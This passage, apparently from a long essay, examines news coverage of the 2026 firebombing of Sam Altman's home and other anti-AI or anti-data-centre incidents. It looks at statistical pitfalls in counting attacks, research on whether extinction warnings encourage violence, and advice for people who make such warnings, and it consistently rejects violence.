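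So if psychosis disappeared, around 95% of violent crime would remain. The defence could still be right, because the crime in question could be among the other 5%. Mental illness is also more common among people who attack alone for a cause. Emily Corner and Paul Gill's *A False Dichotomy?* (2015) found a history of it in about 32% of 119 lone-actor terrorists, compared with about 3% of terrorists who belonged to groups. Some of that gap may come from the sources, since courts and reporters look much harder into the mind of someone who acted alone. About two thirds of the lone attackers had no known history of mental illness.

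Careless wording hurts people unconnected to the case. In an experiment by Emma McGinty and colleagues (2013), Americans who read about a mass shooting by a person with a serious mental illness became more likely to see people with such illnesses as dangerous and less willing to live or work near them. A sentence of context may help, such as "Most people with psychosis never hurt anyone."

Reporters also need to be careful about whom they ask. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an economist who thought the attack was most likely the work of a disturbed individual and then compared it with unrest during the Industrial Revolution. The economist could discuss industrial history but had no better way than any other newspaper reader to judge the accused's mental health. Doctors who have not examined him can explain psychosis but can't say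 whether he had it.

### The gunfire two days later

Early on Sunday 12 April, two days after the firebombing, police went to Altman's neighbourhood to look into what the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) calls "possible shots fired". Officers learned that a car with two people in it had driven past a residence at about that time. They arrested a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old, found three firearms, and booked both for negligent discharge of a gun. The press release does not mention Altman, OpenAI or any damage to a house.

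The San Francisco Standard, citing a police report, wrote that someone in the car fired a single shot near Altman's property and that his guards heard it. By Monday morning, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing suggested anyone was targeting his home. OpenAI may have wanted to calm its staff, so its statement is not conclusive. The police booking supports its account, because it was for a less serious offence than shooting at an inhabited house, which is a separate crime in California. Booking charges can change, but as of early December 2026 no later charging decision is easy to find.

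Many people nevertheless read that Altman's home had been attacked twice. Quiroz-Gutierrez opened with that claim on Tuesday, a day after OpenAI's statement, and did not say until the third paragraph that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* called the gunfire a second attack immediately after mentioning fears of copycats, so readers could easily think a copycat had already struck. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) used "near" in its headline, which matches the evidence much better.

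The order of events explains the mistake. A month earlier, a gunshot in that street would have been a local police matter, and few people outside San Francisco would have heard about it. After the firebombing, reporters covering Altman were looking for a follow-up, and a second attack was the obvious story. The gunshot was therefore counted as AI violence. For this reason, counts based on news reports tend to rise after a famous attack, even if attacks become no more frequent.

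### What the counts include

Specialists were more careful about the gunfire. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing by a security research organisation, counted two incidents in the United States in the month to early May, the firebombing and the shooting at the Indianapolis councillor's home. Lubrano's survey for the ICCT also left out the gunfire. But Lubrano was counting something much broader than violence over extinction, as the incidents he lists between November 2025 and April 2026 show:

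| Date and place | Target | Reported grievance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, near Paris | Building site of an AI data centre | Surveillance and the war in Gaza |
| January 2026, Berlin | Power cables | Fossil fuels and AI's use of electricity |
| 3 April, Rome | None, as police arrested a suspect first | Modern technological society as a whole |
| 6 April, Indianapolis | Councillor's home | A local data centre |
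| 7 April, Pisa | University technology centre under construction | Links between research and war |
| 7 April, central France | Electrical sites supplying arms factories | Links between technology and war |
| 10 April, San Francisco | Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Extinction, according to prosecutors |

Only one of the seven incidents concerns extinction. Four have some connection with AI, and anarchist groups claimed four. They are worth studying together because the people responsible may read the same authors or choose similar targets. Lubrano argues that they are neither a coordinated campaign nor isolated events. But a reporter who uses the figure seven in a story about fear of extinction makes the problem look seven times larger than this list shows.

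The label can also blur two different beliefs. Anti-technology extremists want to eradicate technology, while most people who fear extinction from AI want to pause or regulate that one technology, and many of them work in the field. In his January interview the accused called for regulation, so it is not clear that he belongs in Lubrano's category. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, draws a helpful distinction for reporters between people whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one type of it such as AI, and extremists who have other goals and use hostility to technology in pursuit of them. An anarchist who burns cables to protest against a war belongs in the second group.

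Less is known about the Indianapolis shooting than the many references to it suggest. The councillor said he found a note opposing data centres under his doormat. As of mid-April, the police had shared nothing about a suspect or a motive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The note is strong evidence about the grievance but no evidence about who fired, yet Lubrano cites the case as an example of violence by individuals without ties to an ideology or a network.

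Older databases don't have a suitable category for these attacks. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers 750 terrorist attacks and plots in the United States between 1994 and July 2025. Its definition of left-wing terrorism includes violence in support of environmental causes and against capitalism. Someone who attacked a data centre over its water use would therefore count as a left-wing terrorist, but someone who attacked it for fear of human extinction would have no obvious place. Lubrano wants researchers to reclassify older cases, and points out that databases have often listed even the Unabomber as an environmentalist. CTC Sentinel, a journal published at West Point, cautions that no court has established the allegations about the two April attacks, and suggests that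 such grievances do not fit the familiar ideological categories.

In October 2026 CSIS returned to the subject with McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), which examines the record of anti-AI violence and how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past. The question in the title suits such a short record better than April's confident headlines did.

### When a handful becomes a wave

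McCabe had already been in a dispute over conclusions drawn from a small number of incidents. In 2025 he and Daniel Byman reported for CSIS, based on five incidents, that left-wing attacks and plots had outnumbered far-right ones in the first half of the year and that 2025 was on pace to be the left's most violent year in over three decades. Jensen and Cooter (2025) argued in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence* that the report had fatal flaws and could feed false beliefs about political violence. Byman told LAist (2025) that he had hoped to bring some data to the discussion.

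Five incidents in about six months are too few to project a yearly total with any confidence. That pace suggests ten a year, but if incidents happen independently, the count is compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 3 to about 23 a year. The choice of verb therefore matters. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Is left-wing terrorism on the rise in the US?* compares an Atlantic headline, which declared left-wing terrorism "on the rise", with a Washington Post headline reporting that left-wing actors had carried out more attacks that year. The analyst judged the Post's headline, which described past attacks rather than a trend, more accurate.

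Percentages can exaggerate a trend when the numbers are small. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks extremism, counted 74 attacks and foiled plots of all kinds in the United States in 2025 (*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, 2026). Deaths rose by 316%, from 12 to 50, and a single attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day killed 14 people. Percentages are even less reliable for AI violence, because a rise from one attack in a year to two in the next is a 100% increase.

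Grouping different grievances together can make coincidences look like a wave of attacks. Suppose five unrelated grievances each led to an average of two attacks a year, at random times. The chance that at least one calendar week in the year would contain two or more attacks is about 4% for any one grievance and about 57% for all five together. An editor who treats data centres, jobs, surveillance, war and extinction as one subject should therefore expect such a week in most years, even if violence is not increasing and no attacker has heard of another.

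A story about a wave might also make violence seem more normal. The best evidence on this comes from much milder behaviour. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini et al., 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers left marked pieces of petrified wood along the paths of a national park in Arizona, where visitors often stole it. When a sign told visitors that many people had taken wood, 7.9% of the pieces disappeared, compared with 1.7% when a sign asked people not to take any. Very few readers are close to setting fire to a house, but those who are would learn from a trend story that others are already acting.

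Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found that Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated how many people in the other party approved of political violence. Learning the true figures reduced their own support for violence, and the effect was still present about a month later. The study concerned party politics and measured only attitudes, but it suggests that accurately reporting how few people approve of violence can reduce support for it. After the April 2026 attack, the Soufan Center found a "limited but notable" number of supportive messages online, far fewer than after the UnitedHealthcare killing. A story that mentions the supportive posts should include that comparison.

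### The danger of playing it down

Reporters can be too cautious about describing a trend. These attacks are so rare that it would take years to establish a trend statistically, and people who might be the next target should not have to wait that long. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, experts worry mostly about extremists using AI and neglect the possibility that extremists will attack it.

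Local officials may be most at risk. The Soufan Center describes an argument by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who wrote the CTC Sentinel article, that as technology executives improve their security, angry people may target officials who have none. A councillor who votes for a data centre has a public address and usually no guards. The center's own survey of online posts found some of the most threatening language in disputes over local planning decisions. In September, Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* that such officials were facing threats in several parts of the country as opposition grew.

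If newspapers covered only attacks on famous executives, or dropped a story because two cases don't make a trend, these officials would be less safe and would have a weaker case for asking their council to pay for protection. That case doesn't depend on a wave of attacks, because thirteen bullets in one councillor's house are reason enough for a council to review its security. Reporters can describe the danger to particular people in full, including threats that led to nothing, without using the word "wave".

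It also helps to count attacks, threats and arrests separately. Police may arrest someone at a public meeting for shouting, for refusing to leave or for making a threat, and a combined total makes the shouting look like violence.

### When critics become suspects

If officials treat criticism of AI as a security problem, lawful critics may suffer. In December 2025 a police intelligence centre in Philadelphia warned other agencies that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the centre's analysts had combed through social media. Their evidence included someone's wish to burn data centres down, a Facebook meme, and references to the fictional revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. The analysts admitted that they had no specific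 information about a planned attack in the area, but listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", which means protest, as an indicator of risk.

The Indianapolis shooting and the April 2026 attack came four months after the centre issued that warning, but they did not prove it right. The warning concerned data centres in Philadelphia and would not have led anyone to either attacker. Nearly everyone who protests against a data centre is harmless, so knowing that someone has protested is almost no help in identifying the few who aren't.

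Lubrano warns that treating hostility to technology as a security threat strengthens the most radical voices. Extremists already claim that the state uses technology to watch and control people, and police monitoring of peaceful critics gives them an example. He also thinks that ignoring or repressing people's concerns could push some towards violence. He does not test this, but monitoring peaceful critics harms free speech whether or not he is right. A resident who learns that the police are reading posts about water bills may stop posting. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that blurring the line between groups such as PauseAI and violent extremists damages both policy and democratic debate.

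Journalists can unintentionally blur the line between violence and ordinary politics. The Soufan Center wrote that "a contagion effect appears to have been in motion" in resistance to data centres. It meant that towns had heard about pollution and noise elsewhere and organised to stop their own projects. Researchers use "contagion" to describe copycat killings, and applying the word to planning objections makes them sound like a disease. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in a paragraph about an escalating pattern of violence, listed the Indianapolis shooting and then a town near St. Louis where voters had removed councillors who approved a data centre. The vote was an alternative to violence and belonged in a different paragraph.

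### Three headlines from the first week

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that a misleading headline could distort what people remembered and concluded even when they had read the accurate article beneath it. In each of these cases from the week of the attack, the article was more careful than its headline.

In its headline for an Associated Press story on 13 April, Fortune invited readers to "Meet the man accused" of throwing the firebomb and called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The headline could have been "Texas man charged with trying to kill OpenAI chief; FBI says he carried anti-AI document".

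The new version drops "Meet" because it introduces the accused as a celebrity. "Accused" was correct, but "charged" is equally fair and also shows what stage the case has reached. The new version also leaves out the weapon, which the headline doesn't need. The most important change is to remove "AI doomer", a mocking name for anyone who thinks AI may end in catastrophe. The label defines someone accused of attempted murder by a belief that thousands of peaceful people share. The new version replaces it with an allegation and its source. The agency's own headline was better, because *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home opposed AI* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) attributed his opposition to court documents.

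On the same day, ABC News published the headline "OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire, days after Molotov cocktail attack: Police". A headline that fits the evidence would be "Two arrested after possible gunshot near OpenAI chief's home; target unclear".

"Struck by gunfire" becomes "possible gunshot near" because the police reported only possible shots in their release and mentioned no damage. "Police" is dropped because they did not mention Altman in that release. "Days after" was true, but next to the word "attack" it suggests a series, so the firebombing moves to the body of the story. "Target unclear" moves a point from Shapiro's fourth paragraph to the headline. Once OpenAI had said the shot was unrelated, ABC could have changed the headline again and added a note explaining why.

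On 16 April, Fortune's AI newsletter ran the headline "Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent". An alternative would have been "More Americans are uneasy about AI; police are investigating two attacks".

The first half stays because the article has evidence for it. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively, and a Gallup poll in which anger about AI among Generation Z rose from 22% to 31% in a year. The second half is cut because it makes public opinion responsible for the violence. Gallup linked the young people's anger to fears about entry-level jobs, while the man accused of attacking Altman's home allegedly feared extinction, so there is no reason to think one feeling turned into the other. "Starting to" also implies that more attacks will follow. "Two attacks" refers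 to San Francisco and Indianapolis and leaves out the gunfire, whose target Nolan described as unclear. Readers can check that number, and an editor can correct it if the police later reach a different conclusion about either case.

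## Do warnings of extinction lead to violence, and what should those who give them say?

Within days of the April 2026 attack, people were arguing about whether those who warn of extinction had helped to cause it. If they had, warning less might help prevent violence, but it would also leave the public less informed about a risk that many experts take seriously.

### Who got the blame

On Sunday 12 April Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomers" should look hard at what they had "helped incite". He called the attack the logical outcome of the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reported his post and a call by Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, for the country to reflect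 on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence.

Altman partly blamed the press. In a blog post hours after the firebombing, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he complained of an "incendiary" article about him. The article was a long New Yorker investigation published a few days earlier. He said he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. When people objected, he replied that "incendiary" was a bad choice of word and that he wished he had not used it.

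Others pointed out that AI executives give the same warnings. Casey Newton collected examples in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were summoning a demon. Newton condemned the violence but found Altman's call for calmer language unconvincing, because OpenAI had lobbied against laws that would have given the public some control over AI.

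The dispute also reached OpenAI's staff. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, told a newspaper that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Duffy reports that Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers. Wolfe softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks, which suggests shortened quotations were making the quarrel worse.

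By July, extremism researchers were blaming the industry too. Combs reported the view that calling AI unstoppable makes people desperate. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argued that people who believe an apocalypse is near are more willing to take extreme action, and that executives had often led the way in describing one.

### Testing the accusations

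"Incite" has a narrow meaning in American law. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A book that asks governments to agree to a treaty clearly does not meet that standard.

Krishnan may have meant only that the warnings contributed, which is more plausible. In his January interview the accused traced his fear to videos arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, so without such warnings he might never have had it. But nearly everyone who watched those videos stayed peaceful, and any warning about a real danger could give a violent person a reason to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, noted in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nobody knows how much the rhetoric in PauseAI's forum affected the accused and how much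 his existing fear drew him there.

The dates count against Altman's explanation. The article appeared a few days before the attack, but the accused had written to a podcast producer in January about killing executives, and prosecutors say he planned the attack for weeks. The article could at most have affected when he acted, and there is no public evidence that he had read it.

*Beyond Misuse*, a CTC Sentinel article by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, gives some support to the theory about talk of AI as unstoppable. He argues that because extinction is a harm that has not happened yet, fear of it can lead to violence only if people find the threat credible and also believe that lawful ways of preventing it are closed. A company that calls superintelligence inevitable while lobbying against regulation encourages both beliefs. Veilleux-Lepage presents this as a framework and does not test it. The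 accused fits it only partly, since in January he still listed regulation and protest as things to try first. It is not known whether he had given up on them by April.

Newton's point about executives shows that the blame was selective, but not that warnings are harmless. If warnings do raise the risk of violence, one from the head of OpenAI could raise it as much as one from a campaigner.

Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone, so belief in a coming apocalypse must explain very little of the violence. Abrams also counts the Zizian killings as evidence, although the public record does not tie those deaths to fear of AI.

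The American dispute over abortion has a longer record. Tens of millions of Americans think abortion kills children, and over more than four decades the National Abortion Federation has counted 11 murders and over 200 arsons and bombings at clinics or against their staff. Most of the anti-abortion movement rejects violence, so people can be morally certain that the stakes are enormous and still act peacefully. In the 1990s some activists circulated "wanted"-style posters naming doctors who performed abortions, and gunmen killed three doctors who had appeared on such posters. A federal appeals court ruled in *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002) that such posters could be threats that the Constitution does not protect. The posters may not have caused the killings, since the attackers could have found the doctors anyway, but the case suggests that identifying particular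 people as killers is more dangerous than stating a general belief.

### Fear with and without something to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about health. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some gruesome and some much milder. The frightening leaflets made students more concerned and more likely to say they wanted a vaccination. But whether they got one depended on whether their leaflet included a map showing the campus clinic and suggested planning a time to go. About 28% of students who received those leaflets got vaccinated, compared with about 3% of those whose leaflets only recommended it. The groups had about 30 students each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large.

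The psychologist Kim Witte developed this into a theory in 1992. People who receive a frightening message first judge how serious and likely the threat is. If it worries them, they consider whether any action would work and whether they could take it. If they think both are true, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control the fear, for example by denying the threat or avoiding the subject.

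Reviews of the evidence disagree about how much the second step matters. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. They found that frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, about 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that described an effective action worked better, but those that didn't describe one did not backfire. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) used only the six studies that varied both the threat and the action and measured behaviour. They found that raising the threat changed what people did only when people also had an effective way to respond. There is good evidence for including an action, but much less that fear without one does harm.

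Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) studied a subject closer to extinction. They had people read articles about climate change that ended either in disaster or in possible solutions. People who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical of global warming after reading the version that ended in disaster.

Some research links thoughts of death to support for violence. In 2006 Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues asked Iranian students to think about either their own deaths or another unpleasant subject. Those who had thought about death preferred a fellow student who supported suicide attacks on Americans, while the others preferred one who opposed them. However, only about 40 students took part. When 21 laboratories later tried to repeat a founding experiment in this field, they found no effect of thinking about death.

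### Violent language and beliefs about opponents

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran the best-known experiments on violent political language. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), he showed Americans political messages that differed only in a few words, such as whether a politician promised to fight or to work for people's future. The violent wording raised support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. Politicians use these metaphors constantly, but the study only measured approval of violence on a questionnaire minutes after people read a message. A prediction of extinction is also not a violent metaphor. The nearest equivalent in the debate about AI would be talk of a "war" on AI companies.

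Research on Democrats and Republicans by Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) suggests that accurate reporting can reduce support for violence. Participants overestimated the other party's support for violence by 245% to 442%. A short correction cut participants' own support for violence by 34% and, in another study, their stated willingness to take part by 44%.

Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022) think that surveys of this kind greatly exaggerate support for violence, because they found that vague questions and inattentive respondents inflated it. Earlier surveys had typically put support at 18.5%, but the figure fell to 2.9% when Westwood's team described specific acts and allowed for people who were not paying attention. This does not refute Mernyk's finding, because random answers can't explain why the corrected group answered differently. But far fewer people may have had any support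 to reduce, and some of the change may have come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted.

None of these studies tested warnings about AI or measured violence, and they were too small to measure it. If a warning led one in a million people who heard it to attack someone, an experiment with 5,000 participants would have about a 0.5% chance of including even one such person, but the same warning heard by 100 million people would lead to 100 attacks.

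Real events are only slightly more informative. Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 passed 100 million views, and as of early December no publicly known attack is linked to it. Even if every view came from a different person, a true rate of about three attacks per 100 million people would still produce no attacks about 5% of the time. Researchers can therefore rule out that warnings commonly lead to violence, but not that they have a small effect.

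Some critics call general warnings "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence more likely without directing any particular person to commit it. Mowshowitz quotes a writer who dismisses the term as unfalsifiable. In principle, a researcher could compare rates of violence among people who had and had not heard the speech, but with so few attacks, the results would be inconclusive for many years. The evidence does not justify confidently applying the label to extinction warnings or confidently rejecting it.

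### The argument from the stakes

Some people argue that if AI is likely to kill everyone, hurting the few people responsible would be justified because it would save billions. Since the April 2026 attack, opponents of AI regulation have made this argument at least as loudly as anyone who fears AI. They say that people who truly expected extinction would already be violent, so peaceful campaigners must be insincere. Mowshowitz, who collected examples, calls this a trap, because anyone who accepts the argument is dangerous and anyone who rejects it can be ignored.

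The argument works only if the stakes are high, violence would reduce the risk, and killing people for that purpose is permissible. Most replies dispute one of the last two assumptions.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, posted three days after the attack, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that violence would not prevent extinction. He thinks an ordinary company would replace a chief executive who was killed or who quit, and other companies would buy the chips of a ruined one. Somebody else would find any researcher's idea a few months later. He also argues that partial success would not help in proportion. Closing one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but stopping 5% of AI research would, in his view, only mean that everyone dies slightly later. He concludes that only a ban in every country could work, and that only governments can impose one.

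A reader commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* thought Yudkowsky's argument missed how a would-be attacker reasons. Such a person might believe that removing one influential executive would at least gain time. The argument partly answers this, since a short delay changes little unless somebody uses it. But it does not prove that no individual ever affects the pace of a technology, and it would be unwise to rest the whole case against murder on a claim about how companies replace their leaders.

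Even a short delay would have to be weighed against the harm that violence does to the cause. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay published online before the attack, lists 18 ways in which violence could increase the danger. For example, China might refuse to negotiate with any movement linked to terrorism, companies might become more secretive, and frightened executives might hurry. These are predictions, some more convincing than others, but they show why raising the stakes does not help the argument for violence. As Soares puts it in a sentence Mowshowitz quotes, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." If violence would make extinction more likely, then the worse extinction is, the stronger the reason to avoid violence.

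Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. The usual source is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. These campaigns tried to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, which is very different from trying to regulate an industry. Movements may also turn violent because they are already losing, which would explain some of the gap.

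Experiments on public opinion are closer to the AI case. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay summarised a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protests improved opinion of the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent ones had no clear effect in either direction (estimate −0.04, interval −0.19 to 0.12). Duffy also quotes the sociologist Doug McAdam, who says that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible. It is therefore reasonable to predict that violence will discredit the cause, but this is less certain than many people who say it suppose.

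That is why the moral reply matters most. Killing Altman would be wrong even if it delayed AI. He was asleep in a house with other people in it, and he had attacked nobody. The law allows force in defense of others only against an immediate threat, partly because people are often wrong about distant ones. A rule that allowed violence by anyone who was sure enough would also allow it by people who were just as sure of the opposite. Mowshowitz notes that some AI enthusiasts already call opponents murderers because they think delaying AI delays cures for disease, and that one investor reportedly called for violence against the AI critic Gary Marcus.

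Yudkowsky has also had to defend himself against the charge that he supports violence. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if it broke an international ban. He distinguishes this from an attack by an individual, because people can learn what the law requires and avoid its penalties, while nobody can predict what will provoke a vigilante. People can reasonably oppose his proposed treaty, which could lead to war. But calling for a law that the state might enforce is a normal part of politics, and reporting it as a call for people to attack data centres is inaccurate.

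### Does answering the argument spread it?

A rebuttal repeats the argument it answers, so some readers will meet that argument for the first time. Research on misinformation suggests that this danger is usually small. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick (2020) found no strong evidence that correcting a false claim leads people who had never heard it to believe it. Some evidence also suggests that warning people in advance can help. Kurt Braddock's *Vaccinating Against Hate* (2022) found that people who read a warning about extremist propaganda, with arguments against it, were less inclined to support the group behind it after seeing the propaganda itself. The participants were ordinary Americans, who were unlikely to join an extremist group anyway.

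A long rebuttal of violence on practical grounds has drawbacks too. The first reply to *Rejecting Violence* disputed its assumptions about targets and tactics, as though the only question were whether violence could work. Another reader pointed out that people who support terrorism would never post their objections, so the writer would not learn which points had failed. The writer admitted leaving out the best case for violence, for fear that someone would quote it out of context.

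The January interview with the accused gives another reason not to rely solely on the argument that violence won't work. He told Mills that killing Altman would be unwise because one person could do little, which is close to Yudkowsky's own argument. If prosecutors are right, this reasoning didn't stop him ten weeks later. The defence says he was psychotic by then, in which case perhaps no argument would have stopped him.

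Mowshowitz explains that campaigners emphasise practical objections to violence because almost everyone already agrees that murder is wrong. That makes sense among friends, but opponents take leaving out the moral objection as a hint that campaigners would kill if they thought it would succeed, and a frightened reader might conclude the same. It is better to say first that violence is wrong, then that it would not make anyone safer, and stop there. Researchers should also answer the argument for violence where it is already circulating, without reprinting the taunts of people who hope to provoke an attack.

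Yudkowsky points out that the people who use those taunts to urge attacks on AI companies want AI to advance quickly. They would not ask for violence if they expected it to slow AI down. This is worth repeating to young people who feel accused of cowardice.

### What the groups and writers said

Organisations and writers who warn about extinction all rejected the attack, but they gave different reasons and took different amounts of responsibility for their own language:

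| Who | Reason given against violence | Response to criticism of their language |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | It contradicts the group's purpose and, in a later post, is "morally wrong" | Called attempts to link it to the attack opportunistic, and later promised respectful dialogue and hope |
| Stop AI | The group has always followed nonviolent activism | Said its two co-founders no longer belonged to it |
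| Yudkowsky | It cannot stop AI and harms the cause | Leaders should urge restraint, as they do, and keep speaking |
| Mowshowitz | It is immoral and would be even if it worked | Listed phrases that his own side should drop |
| Kairos | It is wrong whatever the cause | Rejected blame but called for continuing work to prevent radicalisation |

Perhaps the most useful short answer came from Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He told the Washington Post, in a report republished by the Inquirer, that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be an active effort. He made this point without conceding that the warnings were false or that the safety community was guilty.

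Stop AI says it has always followed nonviolence, but it had to add an explanation. Duffy reports that the group removed its co-founders after they made what it called provocative statements about violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of its current leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

PauseAI similarly argued in its statement that without organised peaceful movements, isolated, desperate people would act alone. Mowshowitz thought this part of the statement risked inflaming matters. The claim may be true, but in a statement about an attack it can sound like a warning of what will happen if the movement doesn't get its way. The group's later post, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, was better. It said that PauseAI avoids personal attacks because they are unethical,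 whether or not they would help its campaign, and that a pause is achievable.

The clearest statement came from the Future of Life Institute, which has a large stake in the debate. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre expressed relief that nobody was hurt, called the attack "utterly indefensible" and asked the police to hold those responsible to account.

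### Advice for people who warn about extinction

No one has tested whether any of this advice prevents attacks. The advice to offer people an action they can take has the best experimental support, though that support comes from health research. Most of the rest depends on judgement about fairness and modest precautions.

**Warnings should state the risk with its uncertainty.** A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction should say so, and say over what period and on what assumptions. One who thinks the chance is 90% should say that too, since the aim is accuracy rather than reassurance. Mowshowitz accepts conditional claims, such as that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, from people who really believe them. Counting down to an extinction presented as certain is harder to justify, because few researchers are that sure and someone who thinks nothing can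 be done has less reason to be patient, though this last point is a judgement. Experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating uncertainty as a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly.

**Warnings should name something lawful that people can do.** Leventhal's experiment suggests that the action should be specific. "Contact your representative" resembles the leaflets that only recommended a vaccination, while the name of a bill, the date of its hearing and a link for submitting comments resemble the map. Not everyone can do technical research, so the suggestions should include things open to a student with no money, such as a local meeting or a lawful protest. Warnings also have to be honest about how much an action can achieve. People won't believe a researcher who says that one letter will save the world, but they might believe one who describes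 how a large number of letters changed a particular law.

Yudkowsky's argument that no individual can stop AI removes a reason for violence, but on its own it could also remove a frightened person's hope. He follows it with the example of nuclear weapons, which many people in the 1940s expected every country to acquire, but which governments limited by treaty. Companies can help by not calling their products inevitable and not opposing every law that would restrain them. In her June article, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams likewise argues that governments should address the public's grievances as well as police the violence.

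**Warnings should not treat individuals as the obstacle.** Mowshowitz asks people to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, even if they think the words accurate, and to stop saying that companies brought an attack on themselves. The anti-abortion posters are some evidence that naming people as killers is dangerous, and Kalmoe's experiments add a little evidence about violent wording, but the advice is mostly a judgement. It should not protect executives from scrutiny. A researcher can criticise Altman for a decision, a broken promise or a lobbying campaign, and journalists should keep investigating him. None of this requires sharing a home address. "OpenAI opposed this safety bill" is fair criticism, but "this man is going to kill your children" is the kind of statement to avoid. If a sentence would still make sense with somebody else in the job, the company or the policy is probably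 the better subject.

**People who warn of extinction should condemn violence without conditions.** Saying "violence is wrong, but the companies should have expected this" makes the condemnation sound like a formality. The policy argument can wait for another day, or at least go in a separate statement. Mernyk's results indirectly support this advice, because clear condemnations help the public learn how few people who fear AI approve of violence. But nobody should have to prove their innocence repeatedly, and a researcher who stayed off social media that weekend has not endorsed violence by doing so.

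**Those who give warnings should not speculate about the accused.** People who warn of extinction may want to say that he was simply ill, which protects the cause, while their critics may want to say that he was simply logical, which damages it. Both claims prejudge the trial. It is accurate and sufficient to say, "I don't know why he did it, and a court has yet to hear the evidence." Researchers should also not present his fear as proof that the danger is real or that the public is taking it seriously. Fairness is reason enough for this advice, whether or not speculation encourages anyone.

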